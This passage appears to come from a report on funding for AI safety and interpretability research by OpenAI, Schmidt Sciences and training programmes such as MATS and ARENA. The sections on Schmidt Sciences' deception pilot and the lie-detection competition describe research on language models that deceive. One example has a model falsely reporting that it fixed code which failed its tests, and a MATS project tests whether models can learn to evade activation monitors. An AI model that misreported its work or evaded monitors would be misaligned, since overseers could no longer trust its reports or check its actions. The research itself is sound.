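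The Oxford award is the only one with a clear research direction. The team planned to use mechanistic interpretability to study the internal reasoning of language models, according to *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), from Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Philip Torr led the project with Christian Schroeder de Witt, and the grant funded the doctoral research of Constantin Venhoff, whose ideas formed the core of the proposal. The department did not give the amount.

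The reported acceptance rate was below 2%. Oxford's award and the 14 American ones make at least 15, so if that rate is right, OpenAI would have received more than 750 applications. Demand far exceeded the money available, but the rate does not show how many of the rejected proposals were good or concerned interpretability.

Only one of the 15 awards is confirmed as interpretability work, and the other 14 have no stated direction, so interpretability's share can't be estimated from these records. The recipients' names give little indication of what the grants funded. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that builds and studies openly available models, does interpretability research, but its grant could equally have been for something else. Princeton and Stanford both had researchers in the interpretability group of Open Philanthropy's 2021 call, but the tax return does not name the people who received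 OpenAI's money.

The papers are harder still to trace. The tax return does not link any grant to a publication, and Oxford made its announcement before the funded work was done. Researchers usually thank their funders in their papers, so grantees' acknowledgements could fill some of the gap. But a list compiled that way would omit every project that produced no paper, making the programme look more productive than it was. The public record therefore shows that a few million dollars reached respectable laboratories, but it is not enough to judge what OpenAI or Schmidt got for the money.

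### After the team was gone

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, as the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company. Both had contributed to the call for grant applications. The grant programme was then five months old, and OpenAI had been due to pick the winners about two months earlier.

Grantees seem to have kept their money. Oxford announced its award six months after the team ended and described planned research. The nonprofit reported its 14 awards as 2024 grants, but its tax return doesn't list payment dates, so it could have paid many of them before May.

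The grantees probably lost the group at OpenAI most likely to use their results. A grantee who finished a working lie detector in 2025 could still publish it, and other OpenAI staff still worked on safety. But the team that had asked for such a tool, and had presumably read the proposal, no longer existed. This would have mattered most to the newcomers the programme set out to attract, since they had fewer contacts elsewhere in the field.

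OpenAI had not promised a second round in its announcement, and none appears to have followed. A fellow whose year ended in 2025 would have needed another funder. The programme depended on a research team inside a company with many other priorities, so a reorganisation unrelated to the quality of the grants could end it. Open Philanthropy's grantmaking also depended on very few people, but safety grants were a large part of its purpose.

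### A fund shared by four developers

The AI Safety Fund was created in the same months as the fast grants. Its backers were philanthropic partners and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which had already founded an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the fund's size at over $10 million. OpenAI's nonprofit gave $1 million of this in 2024, its largest single grant that year.

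The fund's stated purpose is to promote responsible development, reduce risks and enable "independent, standardized evaluations" of models' capabilities and safety. It doesn't mention interpretability. A white-box project could fit under so broad a purpose, but the emphasis on evaluation favours behavioural testing, which researchers can often do with black-box access.

The fund has announced an initial group of grantees and a later group chosen from more than 100 proposals. The Forum's total is for the whole fund, so it doesn't show how much either group received or how much has gone to research.

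The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed the fund at first. According to AllMind AI's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a machine-generated news summary to be read with some caution, Meridian later announced that it was disbanding and laying off its staff. The companies' own association announced the newer grantees. If the association also chose them, the choice of projects became much less independent of the donors.

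### OpenAI's money in a British fund

In February 2026, according to Business Today (2026), OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. Renaissance Philanthropy, a nonprofit, administers the grant. The pledge was three-quarters the size of the whole fast grants programme, but OpenAI's staff would not choose the research.

*OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*, a summary by the aggregator Particle.news, gives OpenAI's contribution as £5.6 million and the fund's total as more than £27 million, so OpenAI's share is about a fifth. The institute oversees the selection and arranges computing and mentorship. OpenAI said its money would not influence which projects won, and would only let the fund support more approved teams.

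The first round included 60 awards in eight countries. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions, so about 7% succeeded. Griffin treats the £27 million as the amount distributed in the first round, but Particle.news describes it as the total available, with a second round due that summer. The Particle.news account seems more likely, because OpenAI's contribution was meant to pay for additional teams.

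Griffin lists mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science among the subjects of the funded projects. The list does not include interpretability, but it names academic disciplines, and a learning theorist may well study a model's internals. Some of the 60 projects may therefore qualify as interpretability research, but it would be wrong to count the OpenAI donation as interpretability funding.

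The donor and the fund are well separated, but not completely. Schmidt Sciences, which also takes part in the Alignment Project, named Zico Kolter as a member of the advisory board that guides the project's strategy. Kolter is an OpenAI director and chairs its safety and security committee. Yoshua Bengio is also on the advisory board, and LawZero, which he founded, is among the projects that Griffin describes. Such overlaps are common in a small field where the people best able to give advice also hold leading positions. They matter less if the board sets broad strategy and the institute chooses the grant recipients, as the published descriptions indicate.

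### The OpenAI Foundation's plans

The nonprofit behind the 2024 grants has become much richer on paper. It took the name OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed with regulators on its structure. According to Fortune (2026), the agreement left the nonprofit's board in charge of the business and clarified the nonprofit's ownership stake, which OpenAI valued at $130 billion.

The Next Web's *The OpenAI Foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion this year* lists four programme areas for 2026: Alzheimer's disease, jobs, "AI resilience" and community. The planned sum is about 130 times what the nonprofit gave away in 2024. Interpretability is not one of the four areas. It would fit best under AI resilience, but that programme also has to cover subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity.

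The nonprofit's past giving is little help in predicting how the money will be divided. In 2024, more than four-fifths of its giving went to safety, through superalignment grants, the AI Safety Fund and a $333,333 grant to the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Its first large programme after the restructuring instead funded 208 organisations for work such as training young people in technology, teaching AI literacy and supporting veterans' mental health, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025).

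The new plan to spend $1 billion across four areas is not evidence that interpretability researchers will receive even 1% of it. A share that small would still matter to them, because it would equal the entire fast grants programme.

### When a developer chooses the research

There is no public evidence that OpenAI interfered with any grantee's findings. The more ordinary concern is that a company chooses which questions to fund. In its 2023 call, OpenAI assumed that somebody would build superhuman systems and asked how to keep them safe. A researcher who wanted to study whether OpenAI's existing products misled their users could perhaps have fit the project under "honesty", but OpenAI did not write the call for that kind of work.

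For interpretability, access to models matters as much as the choice of topic. OpenAI offered money for computing and salaries, but its announcement did not offer the weights or activations of its own leading models, so grantees would have had to use public ones. A grant without that access leaves the company in control of the test that would matter most for safety. If a university team built a lie detector that worked on a public model, only OpenAI could find out whether it worked on OpenAI's models and decide whether to publish the result.

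Financial dependence was probably a smaller problem in this programme. A one-off grant of $200,000 gives a company little influence over an established professor with other funders. A doctoral student whose whole project depends on the grant is in a weaker position, especially one who hopes to work at the company afterwards. According to its 2024 return, the nonprofit may ask grantees for written agreements and periodic reports. The return gives no terms for particular grants, so it doesn't establish whether grantees had to show OpenAI their papers before publishing them, which is important for judging their independence.

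There is also a decent case for letting developers choose grantees. Their researchers see problems in the largest models before outsiders do, and they know which tools they could use. OpenAI was also willing to fund people with no record in alignment, whom a specialist funder might have passed over. But these advantages depend on the company's experts staying involved, and OpenAI disbanded the team a few months into the programme.

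OpenAI contributes money to the Alignment Project but does not choose which research it funds. If OpenAI disliked the results, it could decline to contribute again, but the fund would lose about a fifth of its resources and could continue. Four rival companies pay into the AI Safety Fund, which protects researchers from the influence of any one of them. It protects them less well from interests that all four share, such as avoiding findings that would invite stricter regulation of the industry.

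The OpenAI Foundation has the sharpest conflict of interest because it controls the company and owns a large part of it. A study showing that OpenAI's models deceive people could reduce the value of the assets that pay for the study. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports OpenAI's answer that keeping equity and control means the Foundation can give more as the company succeeds commercially. That is true, but tying the Foundation's giving to the company's success also creates the conflict. Nonprofit advocates quoted in the article worry about the precedent this sets for corporate philanthropy.

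The Foundation could reduce the conflict by paying for safety research through funds that choose their grantees independently, as OpenAI did in Britain. It could also publish each grant and its purpose when awarding it. Otherwise outsiders will have to rely largely on tax returns. Sam Altman signed the 2024 return in November 2025. On the same schedule, the list of grants from the $1 billion year would appear in late 2027.

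## Schmidt Sciences' safety and interpretability programmes

Eric Schmidt probably supplied about half the money for OpenAI's fast grants, but OpenAI ran that programme. At Schmidt Sciences, the nonprofit he founded with his wife Wendy in 2024, his own staff set the terms of its grants. The organisation first supported a few interpretability researchers through general fellowships, then included a little mechanistic work in a safety programme in 2025, and had opened a call for interpretability alone by March 2026.

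### AI2050 fellowships

AI2050 fellows imagine that AI has been hugely beneficial by 2050, and get two years of funding for work that could help bring that about. Schmidt Sciences promised up to $12 million to 25 fellows (Schmidt Sciences, 2024) and offered more than $18 million to another 28 (Schmidt Sciences, 2025). That averages up to $480,000 per fellow in the first group and more than $640,000 in the second, though senior and early-career fellows may well receive different amounts. A further 28 fellows followed in October 2026.

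Several fellows work on interpretability or close to it. According to Schmidt Sciences, Jacob Steinhardt, a fellow from an earlier cohort, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that builds technology for understanding AI systems. Schmidt Sciences' *Awardees* also lists Hima Lakkaraju, who studies how to explain machine-learning models, and Roger Grosse, who won an interpretability award in Open Philanthropy's 2021 call. Surya Ganguli, another winner of that call, holds an award from a different Schmidt programme, which supports researchers entering new disciplines. Grosse and Ganguli were two of the six people in Open Philanthropy's interpretability group, so the two funders' choices are not entirely independent evidence that the field was promising.

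It is hard to estimate how much of this fellowship money went to interpretability. AI2050 also covers medicine, biology and AI systems that do science, and an interpretability researcher may hold a fellowship for other work. The awardee list doesn't include projects or amounts, and it is incomplete, since it omits Steinhardt. Three fellowships at the average size of those two cohorts would total between $1.4 million and $1.9 million, which is only a rough guide to the scale.

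Another early sign of Schmidt Sciences' interest in interpretability is "Interpretable Foundation Models", a June 2024 piece in its *News and Updates* on the researcher Julius Adebayo. The piece appeared well before Schmidt Sciences issued a call for research in the field.

### Two of the 27 safety projects

In February 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced 27 projects in a new AI Safety Science programme. The projects aim to develop better technical methods for testing and evaluating language models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The average award was about $370,000.

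Grantees could also get computing power from the Center for AI Safety and API access from OpenAI. API access does not normally expose a model's internal activations, so OpenAI's contribution mostly helped researchers doing black-box work.

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* gives the titles of the 27 projects but no abstracts, so counting those that studied model internals requires a rule. A reasonable rule is to include a project only if its title or a published description indicates that researchers will examine or change a model's weights, activations or internal representations. This excludes projects that study only behaviour, even if they use a model with public weights.

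| Project | Counted? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Interpretability to Detect Test Set Contamination | Yes | The title names the method |
| Mechanistic Cognitive Alignment for Morally Guided Decision-Making | Yes | "Mechanistic" most naturally refers to internal mechanisms |
| Understanding the Mechanism of Adversarial Transfer Across AI Models | Borderline, no | "Mechanism" could mean any cause |
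| Tracing and Eliminating Harmful Capabilities Across Model Generations | Borderline, no | The tracing could use weights, training data or behaviour |
| Multiagent-Based T&E Environment Construction | Borderline, no | The project compares levels of access to models, perhaps including access to weights |

By this rule, 2 of the 27 projects (7%) are interpretability research. Including all three borderline cases would raise the share to 19%. Schmidt Sciences has not published the individual award amounts, but if all awards were equal, the two clear cases would together receive about $740,000.

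Outside descriptions clarify some of the ambiguous project titles. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Kolter Joins New $10M AI Safety Science Program*, Zico Kolter will study why an attack developed for one model also works on others. He might well examine model internals, but the university does not mention it. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, describes Li's project as a virtual environment for automatically attacking and evaluating AI agents. The project is mainly about evaluation, but Li also plans to explore how much access to a model different evaluations need, which could produce useful evidence about white-box methods.

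The clearest interpretability project was about test set contamination rather than hidden deception. Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions leak into a model's training data, so the model can score well from memory. Signs of memorisation in the activations could warn evaluators that a score is too high. This suits a programme about testing, and it would be useful if it worked better than black-box checks such as rewording the questions. Granted AI, a grants aggregator, appears to list the investigators in the same order as the titles, which would match this project with Zhijing Jin of Toronto and Mrinmaya Sachan of ETH Zürich. Another of the 27 projects is about eliciting and testing deception and misinformation, but nothing in its title suggests that it studies model internals.

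The programme has since added 20 projects on inference-time compute, the computation a model does while answering, often by writing out its reasoning. Judging by their titles, none clearly meets the rule. One, on "inference-time intervention", could involve steering, and another concerns reasoning a model does without words. Several others concern whether written reasoning is legible or faithful to how the model reached its answer. If it is, overseers can learn a lot by reading it, which makes reading it a stronger alternative to interpretability. The strict count is still two of all 47 projects, or 4%.

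Schmidt Sciences drew on an advisory board that, according to Granted AI, includes an OpenAI staff member and an Open Philanthropy programme officer. OpenAI also supplied the API access, and Kolter sits on OpenAI's board. These links are another reason not to treat the funders' views of interpretability as independent, though they do not show that anyone received favourable treatment.

### The 2026 Trustworthy AI call

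Schmidt Sciences now runs the programme as Science of Trustworthy AI. The 2026 call, which closed on 17 May, allowed much larger awards, with up to $1 million in one tier and $1 million to $5 million or more in the other, for projects lasting one to three years. A single $5 million award would equal half the funding for the original 27-project programme. Staff were most interested in ambitious proposals for the upper tier, where they gave priority to projects that were a main focus for the lead investigator.

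Interpretability appears in several parts of the research agenda but has no part of its own. Schmidt Sciences asked when models behave as if they have internal representations of beliefs and goals. It also asked whether researchers can look inside a model and detect that it has learned a substitute goal, such as winning a user's approval instead of being helpful. Finally, it asked when mechanistic interventions have advantages over training a model on its behaviour, which left researchers free to conclude that they rarely do.

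Other questions in the agenda concern lie detectors, whether white-box or black-box. Schmidt Sciences asked what evidence would justify relying on a detector in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use), and what would show that the detector was not reliable enough. But counting the whole call as interpretability funding would be a mistake, because much of the agenda concerns evaluation, supervision of superhuman systems and the risks of many AI agents interacting, and researchers could do most of that work without looking inside a model.

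Schmidt Sciences also listed common reasons why proposals are uncompetitive. Some offer a tool or benchmark without a credible argument that it measures what it is supposed to. Others have vague plans to "explore" a topic without specific experiments and baselines, or lack an explanation of what anyone would learn if the project failed. These are sensible criteria for interpretability, where researchers can find interesting structure in a model without learning whether the method is useful.

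According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), a multi-year project receives a series of one-year gifts, each dependent on progress towards the goals in its proposal. This gives staff a regular chance to stop funding a method that keeps performing worse than its baselines, but only if the proposal made beating a baseline one of the goals, because a team that promised to find new features could make excellent progress without improving safety. Yearly funding also makes it harder to hire people for several years, though Schmidt Sciences will consider paying more up front where the law or university rules require it.

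Companies can be partners on projects but cannot lead them. A university can use at most 10% of an award for overheads, such as buildings and administration, and has to cover any remaining overheads from other funds.

### The interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences' separate interpretability pilot was much narrower, inviting proposals for detecting and reducing deceptive behaviour in language models. Projects could last one to three years and request $300,000 to $1 million regardless of length, with the same 10% limit on overheads. UCSC's *Open call* (2026), a notice to researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, gives the same terms, with a deadline of 26 May and decisions in the summer.

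The $300,000 minimum was six times the low end of Open Philanthropy's usual range in 2025. It favoured researchers with an institution and a team over individuals who wanted six months' salary to try an idea. Applicants could ask for money for computing or for time on Schmidt Sciences' own machines. They could also get help from software engineers and credits for commercial models. Staff and outside reviewers would judge each proposal on its fit with the agenda, scientific rigour, potential impact, feasibility, team and cost.

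Schmidt Sciences listed three directions for researchers: building tools to detect deceptive behaviour, developing ways to steer models towards truthfulness, and applying either kind of method to a practical problem. Researchers on an applied project might use a detector to test whether another training technique makes a model more or less truthful. They might also design a display that shows users how truthful an answer seems, or test whether a more truthful model helps people make better decisions.

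Schmidt Sciences called interpretability "uniquely promising" for reducing these risks and cited research to support its claim that trained probes were the best detectors at the time. It also acknowledged that no detector yet worked on every kind of deception and that steering could not reliably make a model completely truthful.

### What a model "internally represents to be true"

For the first direction, Schmidt Sciences counted behaviour as deceptive if a model's words or actions conflict with what it "internally represents to be true", or with the action it represents as best. This definition separates lies from mistakes. A model that tells a user Sydney is the capital of Australia is mistaken if it has learned the wrong fact, but deceptive if it represents Canberra as the capital, even though its output is the same.

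Researchers need to know which case they are looking at before they can score a lie detector. They can find out in several ways, but none is fully satisfactory.

| How researchers decide what the model believes | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Check the statement against the facts | Honest mistakes look like lies |
| Ask again when the model has no apparent reason to lie | A model that always lies about the subject looks honest |
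| Train a known secret or goal into the model | The artificial lie may differ from one that arises by itself |
| Read the belief from the activations | The label relies on the kind of tool the researchers want to test |

The last method is circular. If one probe is used to label which answers are lies and a second probe gives the same labels, both could be tracking something else, such as whether a statement sounds controversial. Researchers can avoid some of these problems by using several methods and keeping only the cases where the methods agree. But these would be the easiest cases, so the detector would probably look better than it is.

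A more basic difficulty is that a model may not have one stable representation of what is true. It could have separate representations of what experts think, what the user thinks and what usually follows in a text, and use different ones in different conversations. In its Trustworthy AI agenda, Schmidt Sciences treats it as an open question when models behave as if they have beliefs. The pilot's definition requires an answer, at least for the cases a researcher wants to study.

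The same call also gives a longer list of deceptive behaviours that is broader than its definition, including leaving out relevant information, sounding too confident, flattering the user at the expense of the truth, evading a question and tampering with evidence. Many of these need not involve a false statement. A model could recommend a medicine and accurately describe its benefits, but leave out information it has about a dangerous side effect. A probe for false statements would have nothing to detect. Good results on plain falsehoods are therefore weak evidence that a detector would catch the other behaviours.

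### How the terms select research

Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that outperform baselines with no access to the weights, to prove that understanding a model's internals can benefit researchers. Unlike Open Philanthropy in 2025, it did not mention combining methods that use the internals with methods that don't. Read strictly, its rule would exclude a probe that performs worse than the baseline overall but catches lies the baseline misses. Reviewers may have been more flexible, since the call also covered trade-offs between a monitor's accuracy and its efficiency, and a probe that needs little compute might have a good case on those grounds.

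As in Open Philanthropy's call, steering projects had to compete with prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. Schmidt Sciences calls fine-tuning a black-box method, although the term doesn't usually cover methods that change a model's weights. Fine-tuning doesn't require understanding what the weights do, so the comparison shows whether that understanding helps researchers change a model's behaviour better than they could by training on examples. Schmidt Sciences also expected a good steering method to change the targeted behaviour without unwanted side effects, and to work in realistic tests on deception the model produces itself.

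The pilot excluded much of mainstream interpretability. It ruled out new ways of training sparse autoencoders unless the researchers measured their effect on monitoring or steering. It also ruled out general auditing tools, methods for drawing out a model's hidden capabilities, and the use of interpretability in science, unless the project also assessed deceptive behaviour. These terms were nearly the opposite of Chris Olah's for Open Philanthropy in 2021, which favoured open-ended explanation over probes for a chosen property. The pilot suited such probes and excluded explanations of circuits unrelated to deceptive behaviour.

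A small pilot that pays only for measured usefulness seems a reasonable addition, because other funders and company teams were already paying for basic work and sparse autoencoders had attracted plenty of researchers. If every funder demanded quick results, the field would probably miss some basic discoveries that take longer than three years and have no measurable use at first. A tool for detecting deception may depend on such discoveries.

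Schmidt Sciences also welcomed negative results on steering, specifically evidence of where fine-tuning consistently beats methods inspired by interpretability. Few funders request evidence against the approach they are funding. The request gave researchers who expect steering to lose a reason to apply, and a grantee whose method fails still has a result that the funder said it wanted. Schmidt Sciences did not make an equivalent request in the call for evidence that black-box monitors consistently beat probes, which would be at least as important for the argument from hidden deception.

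However, Schmidt Sciences said that signs of "meaningful progress" in the pilot "may unlock a significantly larger investment", without defining progress or giving the size of either budget. The prospect of more money gives grantees, and the staff who would run the larger programme, a reason to present results favourably. A threshold set in advance would reduce this problem. For example, Schmidt Sciences could have required white-box detectors to catch more lies than the best black-box monitor on datasets that neither team had seen, at the same false-alarm rate.

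### A direct test of white-box access

Schmidt Sciences was already helping to run a similar test, a lie-detection competition it opened in March 2026 with Cadenza Labs, a research group, and NDIF, a project that gives researchers access to the internals of large public models. According to the three organisations' *Red Team*, the main aim is to find out which methods best detect lies and how far access to weights and activations improves on black-box tools.

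In the competition, red teams create datasets of lies told by models, and blue teams build detectors to catch them. The blue teams develop their detectors on Liars' Bench, a public set of 72,863 labelled examples from four open-weight models. They have to build general detectors, not one for each dataset. The red teams keep their new data private until the competition ends, which makes it harder for blue teams to tune their detectors to the particular lies in the test.

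A red team gets $10,000 and up to $2,000 of computing when the organisers accept its proposal, and another $15,000 if it delivers the agreed dataset. The maximum of $27,000 per team is less than a tenth of the smallest award in the pilot. The teams' work gives the funder evidence directly relevant to deciding whether to expand the pilot.

Schmidt Sciences, NDIF and Cadenza Labs count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it is under no direct pressure to lie. In one of their examples, a model sees that its code has failed the tests, then reports that it has fixed the code and that the code runs. This definition is practical for labelling data, but a model that has learned to lie consistently about something would pass as honest. The organisers allow red teams to train lies into models, which should give the organisers some cases of consistent lying where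 they know the truth. Success on fixed transcripts from public models would still not guarantee that a detector works on a company's strongest model while it is in use.

### Awards from the 2026 calls

Applicants to both calls were due to hear back in the summer of 2026, but Schmidt Sciences does not appear to have announced any winners. There are none on its *News and Updates* page, where the latest item is from 1 October 2026, or in the news on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, which runs to 28 October. In September the Trustworthy AI programme page still showed only the earlier projects.

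Schmidt Sciences may well have chosen grantees and told them privately. It warned applicants to the Trustworthy AI call that checking a foreign institution's charitable status can take up to 90 days, which could delay payments abroad. But without a published list of awards, outsiders cannot include the pilot in a total for interpretability funding, or check whether the reviewers enforced the baseline rule and funded anyone who expected steering to fail.

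## Fellowships and training programmes

Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot suited people who already had a team. Newcomers more often get their first funding from a training programme. MATS pairs them with experienced mentors for a research project, ARENA is an engineering course, and SPAR offers part-time projects. Anthropic also runs a fellowship. The funders of these programmes pay for places and mostly let others decide what participants study.

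### How a place steers research

Programme staff choose the mentors, who propose projects and pick newcomers to work on them. The newcomers then publish, and employers and grant-makers judge them partly by that work. A mentor who gets ten places instead of one therefore brings nine more people into his or her own speciality.

MATS chose 23 mentors for its winter 2023–24 programme before it chose any participants (then called scholars). Staff considered how much each mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, and how the mentor would otherwise spend the time. MATS couldn't fund every scholar the mentors wanted, so staff gave each extra place to the mentor with whom they expected it to do the most good. One mentor had 10 of the 63 scholars.

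Funders influenced the research topics without selecting anyone. In its account of that winter, MATS said the number of places depended on its funding, which depended somewhat on how enthusiastic funders were about the mentors. Its donors included Open Philanthropy, DALHAP Investments and people giving through Manifund. If those donors liked interpretability, having many interpretability mentors could have brought in money for more places.

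MATS worried that having too many mentors with one style of research might unintentionally shift the whole field. It had about 60 scholars when it estimated that there were about 500 technical safety researchers in total.

The first placement also affected later grants. After the winter programme, 42 scholars applied to the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the EA Funds, for money to continue their projects, and 30 received it. The fund made its own decisions, but MATS mentors had already shaped the projects it was considering.

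Some research grantmakers now also mentor at MATS. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* invites fellows to work as junior grantmakers, who would investigate grants and might write part of a future request for proposals. Two of the four mentors, Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau, list interpretability among their subjects. The arrangement is a sensible way to train grantmakers for a funder that has too few of them. It also means that fellows may help write the terms under which alumni of the training programmes apply for money.

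### Places, stipends and funders

MATS has roughly doubled in size since that winter. It supported about 90 scholars in summer 2024 and 98 in summer 2025. For summer 2026, it received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers (MATS, 2026).

Scholars in the MATS programme earned $40 an hour in summer 2023. MATS and AI Safety Support, the organisation that paid the stipends, then cut the rate to $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month, because many alumni said in a survey that they would have come for less. The saving paid for about 18 more scholars. MATS acknowledged that the survey could not include anyone the old rate had put off, and staff heard of one person who didn't apply because of the cut.

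The summer 2026 fellowship offered each fellow housing, an office, a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks and $12,000 for computing. The stipend works out at about $31 an hour for a 40-hour week, barely changed since the cut. If 120 fellows received the full amounts, stipends and computing for that summer would have cost about $3.2 million.

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) had between 26 and 33 participants in each of its last five London courses. Participants stay for four or five weeks, and ARENA arranges their housing and meals. It received 571 applications for its May and June 2026 course, up from about 370 for the January course. Open Philanthropy gave ARENA a grant of £817,200, about $1 million at the time (*Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, 2025). It classified the grant as "capacity building", so a total of its technical research grants alone would not include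 it.

SPAR is the largest of these programmes by number of participants. Kairos (2026), which runs it, received 6,000 applications for the latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier, and expected to accept well over 500 people. Kairos has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving for the next two years. That is more than Open Philanthropy had planned to spend on its 2025 research call, but the money must also cover student groups, workshops and new organisations. Kairos does not give a separate budget for SPAR or break down SPAR's projects by subject.

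The Anthropic Fellows programme includes interpretability among its subjects. Anthropic pays the fellows, its researchers supervise their projects, and it is also one of the main employers that fellows might hope to join. OpenAI's 2023 fellowship for graduate students left them at their universities, under supervisors with no stake in the company. Anthropic's fellows can get closer to the people who might use their research, but they have less reason to choose questions that the company would rather avoid.

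### Interpretability's share of the places

Only MATS has published enough to show a trend, and even MATS has changed what it counts.

| Period | Measure | Interpretability's share |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Final projects | About 20%, mechanistic only |
| Winter 2023–24 | Talks | 52%, including 37% mechanistic |
| Winter 2023–24 | Scholars' research | 44% |
| Summer 2024 | Scholars' research, as planned | 35% |
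| Summer 2025 | Posters | 15% by track, about 20% by content |

In summer 2023, a third of the final projects at MATS involved evaluations, which test what models can do or how they behave, or demonstrations of risks, while a fifth involved mechanistic interpretability. By the following winter the mechanistic interpretability share had nearly doubled, and interpretability talks filled the first day of the closing symposium.

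MATS decided that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented and planned to support more research on evaluations, oversight and control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do). It aimed for interpretability of all kinds to make up 35% of scholars' research in summer 2024. By one mentor's rough count, the number of mentors working on mechanistic interpretability rose from about 8 of 23 the previous winter to 11 of 39 that summer, but their share fell from about 35% to 28%.

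Interpretability's share of projects had fallen further by 2025. MATS (2025) lists 71 research posters from that summer, 11 of them in the interpretability track. That track includes a project that looks for biases in reward models using only simple language-model tools, and it leaves out at least four projects that study or change a model's internals. One of these four projects tests whether models can learn to evade monitors that read their activations. Reclassifying these five projects gives 14 of 71, or about 20%.

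The number of scholars working on interpretability probably fell too. If interpretability's share of talks and posters matched its share of scholars, the number fell from about 33 in the winter of 2023–24 to about 19 in summer 2025, even though the programme had grown by more than half. Later cohorts will be harder to compare because in 2026 applicants chose among tracks such as "Empirical" and "Theory", and interpretability no longer had its own track.

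MATS said it made the cut to balance its research portfolio, and cited no result showing that interpretability had failed to make models safer. The decision is therefore poor evidence that training money followed safety results. It does show that programme staff were willing to go against applicants' preferences, since interpretability was still the most popular subject among both the 1,331 people and the 54 potential mentors who had applied for the next two programmes.

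ARENA has changed its timetable much less. Its 2023 course already covered transformers (the type of network behind language models) and mechanistic interpretability, and both 2026 courses spent one week out of five on them. The other weeks covered the basics of neural networks, reinforcement learning, evaluations and a final project. Some participants also used interpretability in their projects.

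According to ARENA, the share of participants who named interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum fell from 52% (15 of 29) in the January 2026 course to 35% (9 of 26) in the May and June course. The groups were small and had different backgrounds, so the fall could easily be chance. One participant asked whether ARENA should reduce the emphasis on mechanistic work because the industry's priorities had shifted.

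### From a project to the curriculum

Some papers from MATS projects have become standard reading in the field. According to Longterm Wiki, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* came from MATS and won an Outstanding Paper award at ACL 2024, a leading conference on language processing. Its method computes a steering vector by averaging the difference between a model's activations on examples with and without a given behaviour. One mentor from an earlier programme credited MATS with the "whole line of steering vectors".

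Two projects from Nanda's MATS stream in summer 2025 show how quickly a research topic can reach newcomers. Uzay Macar and Paul Bogdan looked for "thought anchors", the sentences in a model's written reasoning that most affect its conclusion. Anna Soligo and Ed Turner studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to misbehave much more widely. ARENA finished exercises on both topics soon after its January 2026 course ended, as part of its largest expansion to date.

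Some of the same people work in both the training programmes and the AI companies. Arthur Conmy took part in MATS, worked on interpretability at Google DeepMind and now works at Anthropic, according to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*. He has supervised MATS projects and spoken at both of ARENA's 2026 courses. Callum McDougall founded ARENA and wrote the new chapter with the exercises on emergent misalignment and thought anchors. In January 2026 he was on the same Google DeepMind team as Conmy and Nanda.

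A small group of researchers helped choose which topics newcomers learned, supervised some of the newcomers and worked at organisations likely to hire them. This makes for good teaching, since people who use the methods every day know what is worth learning. It also gives their preferences more influence than funders may have intended when they paid for places.

### Where the alumni went

The best alumni survey is from 2024, when MATS asked everyone from its first four programmes what they were doing, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or control, and another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Just over two-thirds had published alignment research during or since the programme.

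The alumni who did not reply could change this result a lot. There must have been about 157 alumni, and the 78% of respondents doing alignment work come to about 56 people. The true share would be 36% if none of the others had stayed in the field and 90% if all of them had. It is probably somewhere in the middle, since people who leave a field have less reason to answer a survey about it.

A survey from late 2025 had 123 respondents, but it is harder to use. MATS (2026) warns that taking part was optional and that engaged, successful alumni were more likely to reply, and it gives no response rate. Its figures for employers also look wrong. It puts 94% of the 18 respondents in the latest group at AI safety organisations and 100% at leading AI companies, which is possible only if nearly all of them were counted in both categories.

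In an advertisement for its programme, MATS told applicants that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni work directly in AI safety or security and that 10% have co-founded safety start-ups. The advertisement does not include the method used to calculate these figures.

The evidence for the other programmes is thinner:

- ARENA surveyed all 26 participants on the last day of its May and June 2026 course. Six had full-time safety jobs lined up, but ARENA notes that all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, and two of those processes resulted from being at ARENA.
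- Kairos identified around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It had an AI agent search for them and then checked the results by hand, which probably missed some. It does not say how many participants it searched for, so nobody can turn the 80 into a success rate.

The counts also overlap, since a person who takes both ARENA and MATS and then gets a job can appear as a success for each programme. ARENA (2025) reports that its alumni have gone on to MATS and to employers such as Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute.

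Joseph Bloom's career shows how hard it is to assign credit. He joined Nanda's stream at MATS in the winter of 2023–24 and now heads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute, according to MATS. MATS may have helped him a great deal, but he had received a Manifund regrant before he joined.

None of these surveys has a control group, but MATS asked its winter 2023–24 scholars what they would have done without the programme. Of those scholars, 37% thought they would have done alignment research anyway, alone or with another mentor. This suggests that MATS changed what most of them did that winter, though not necessarily what they did a year later.

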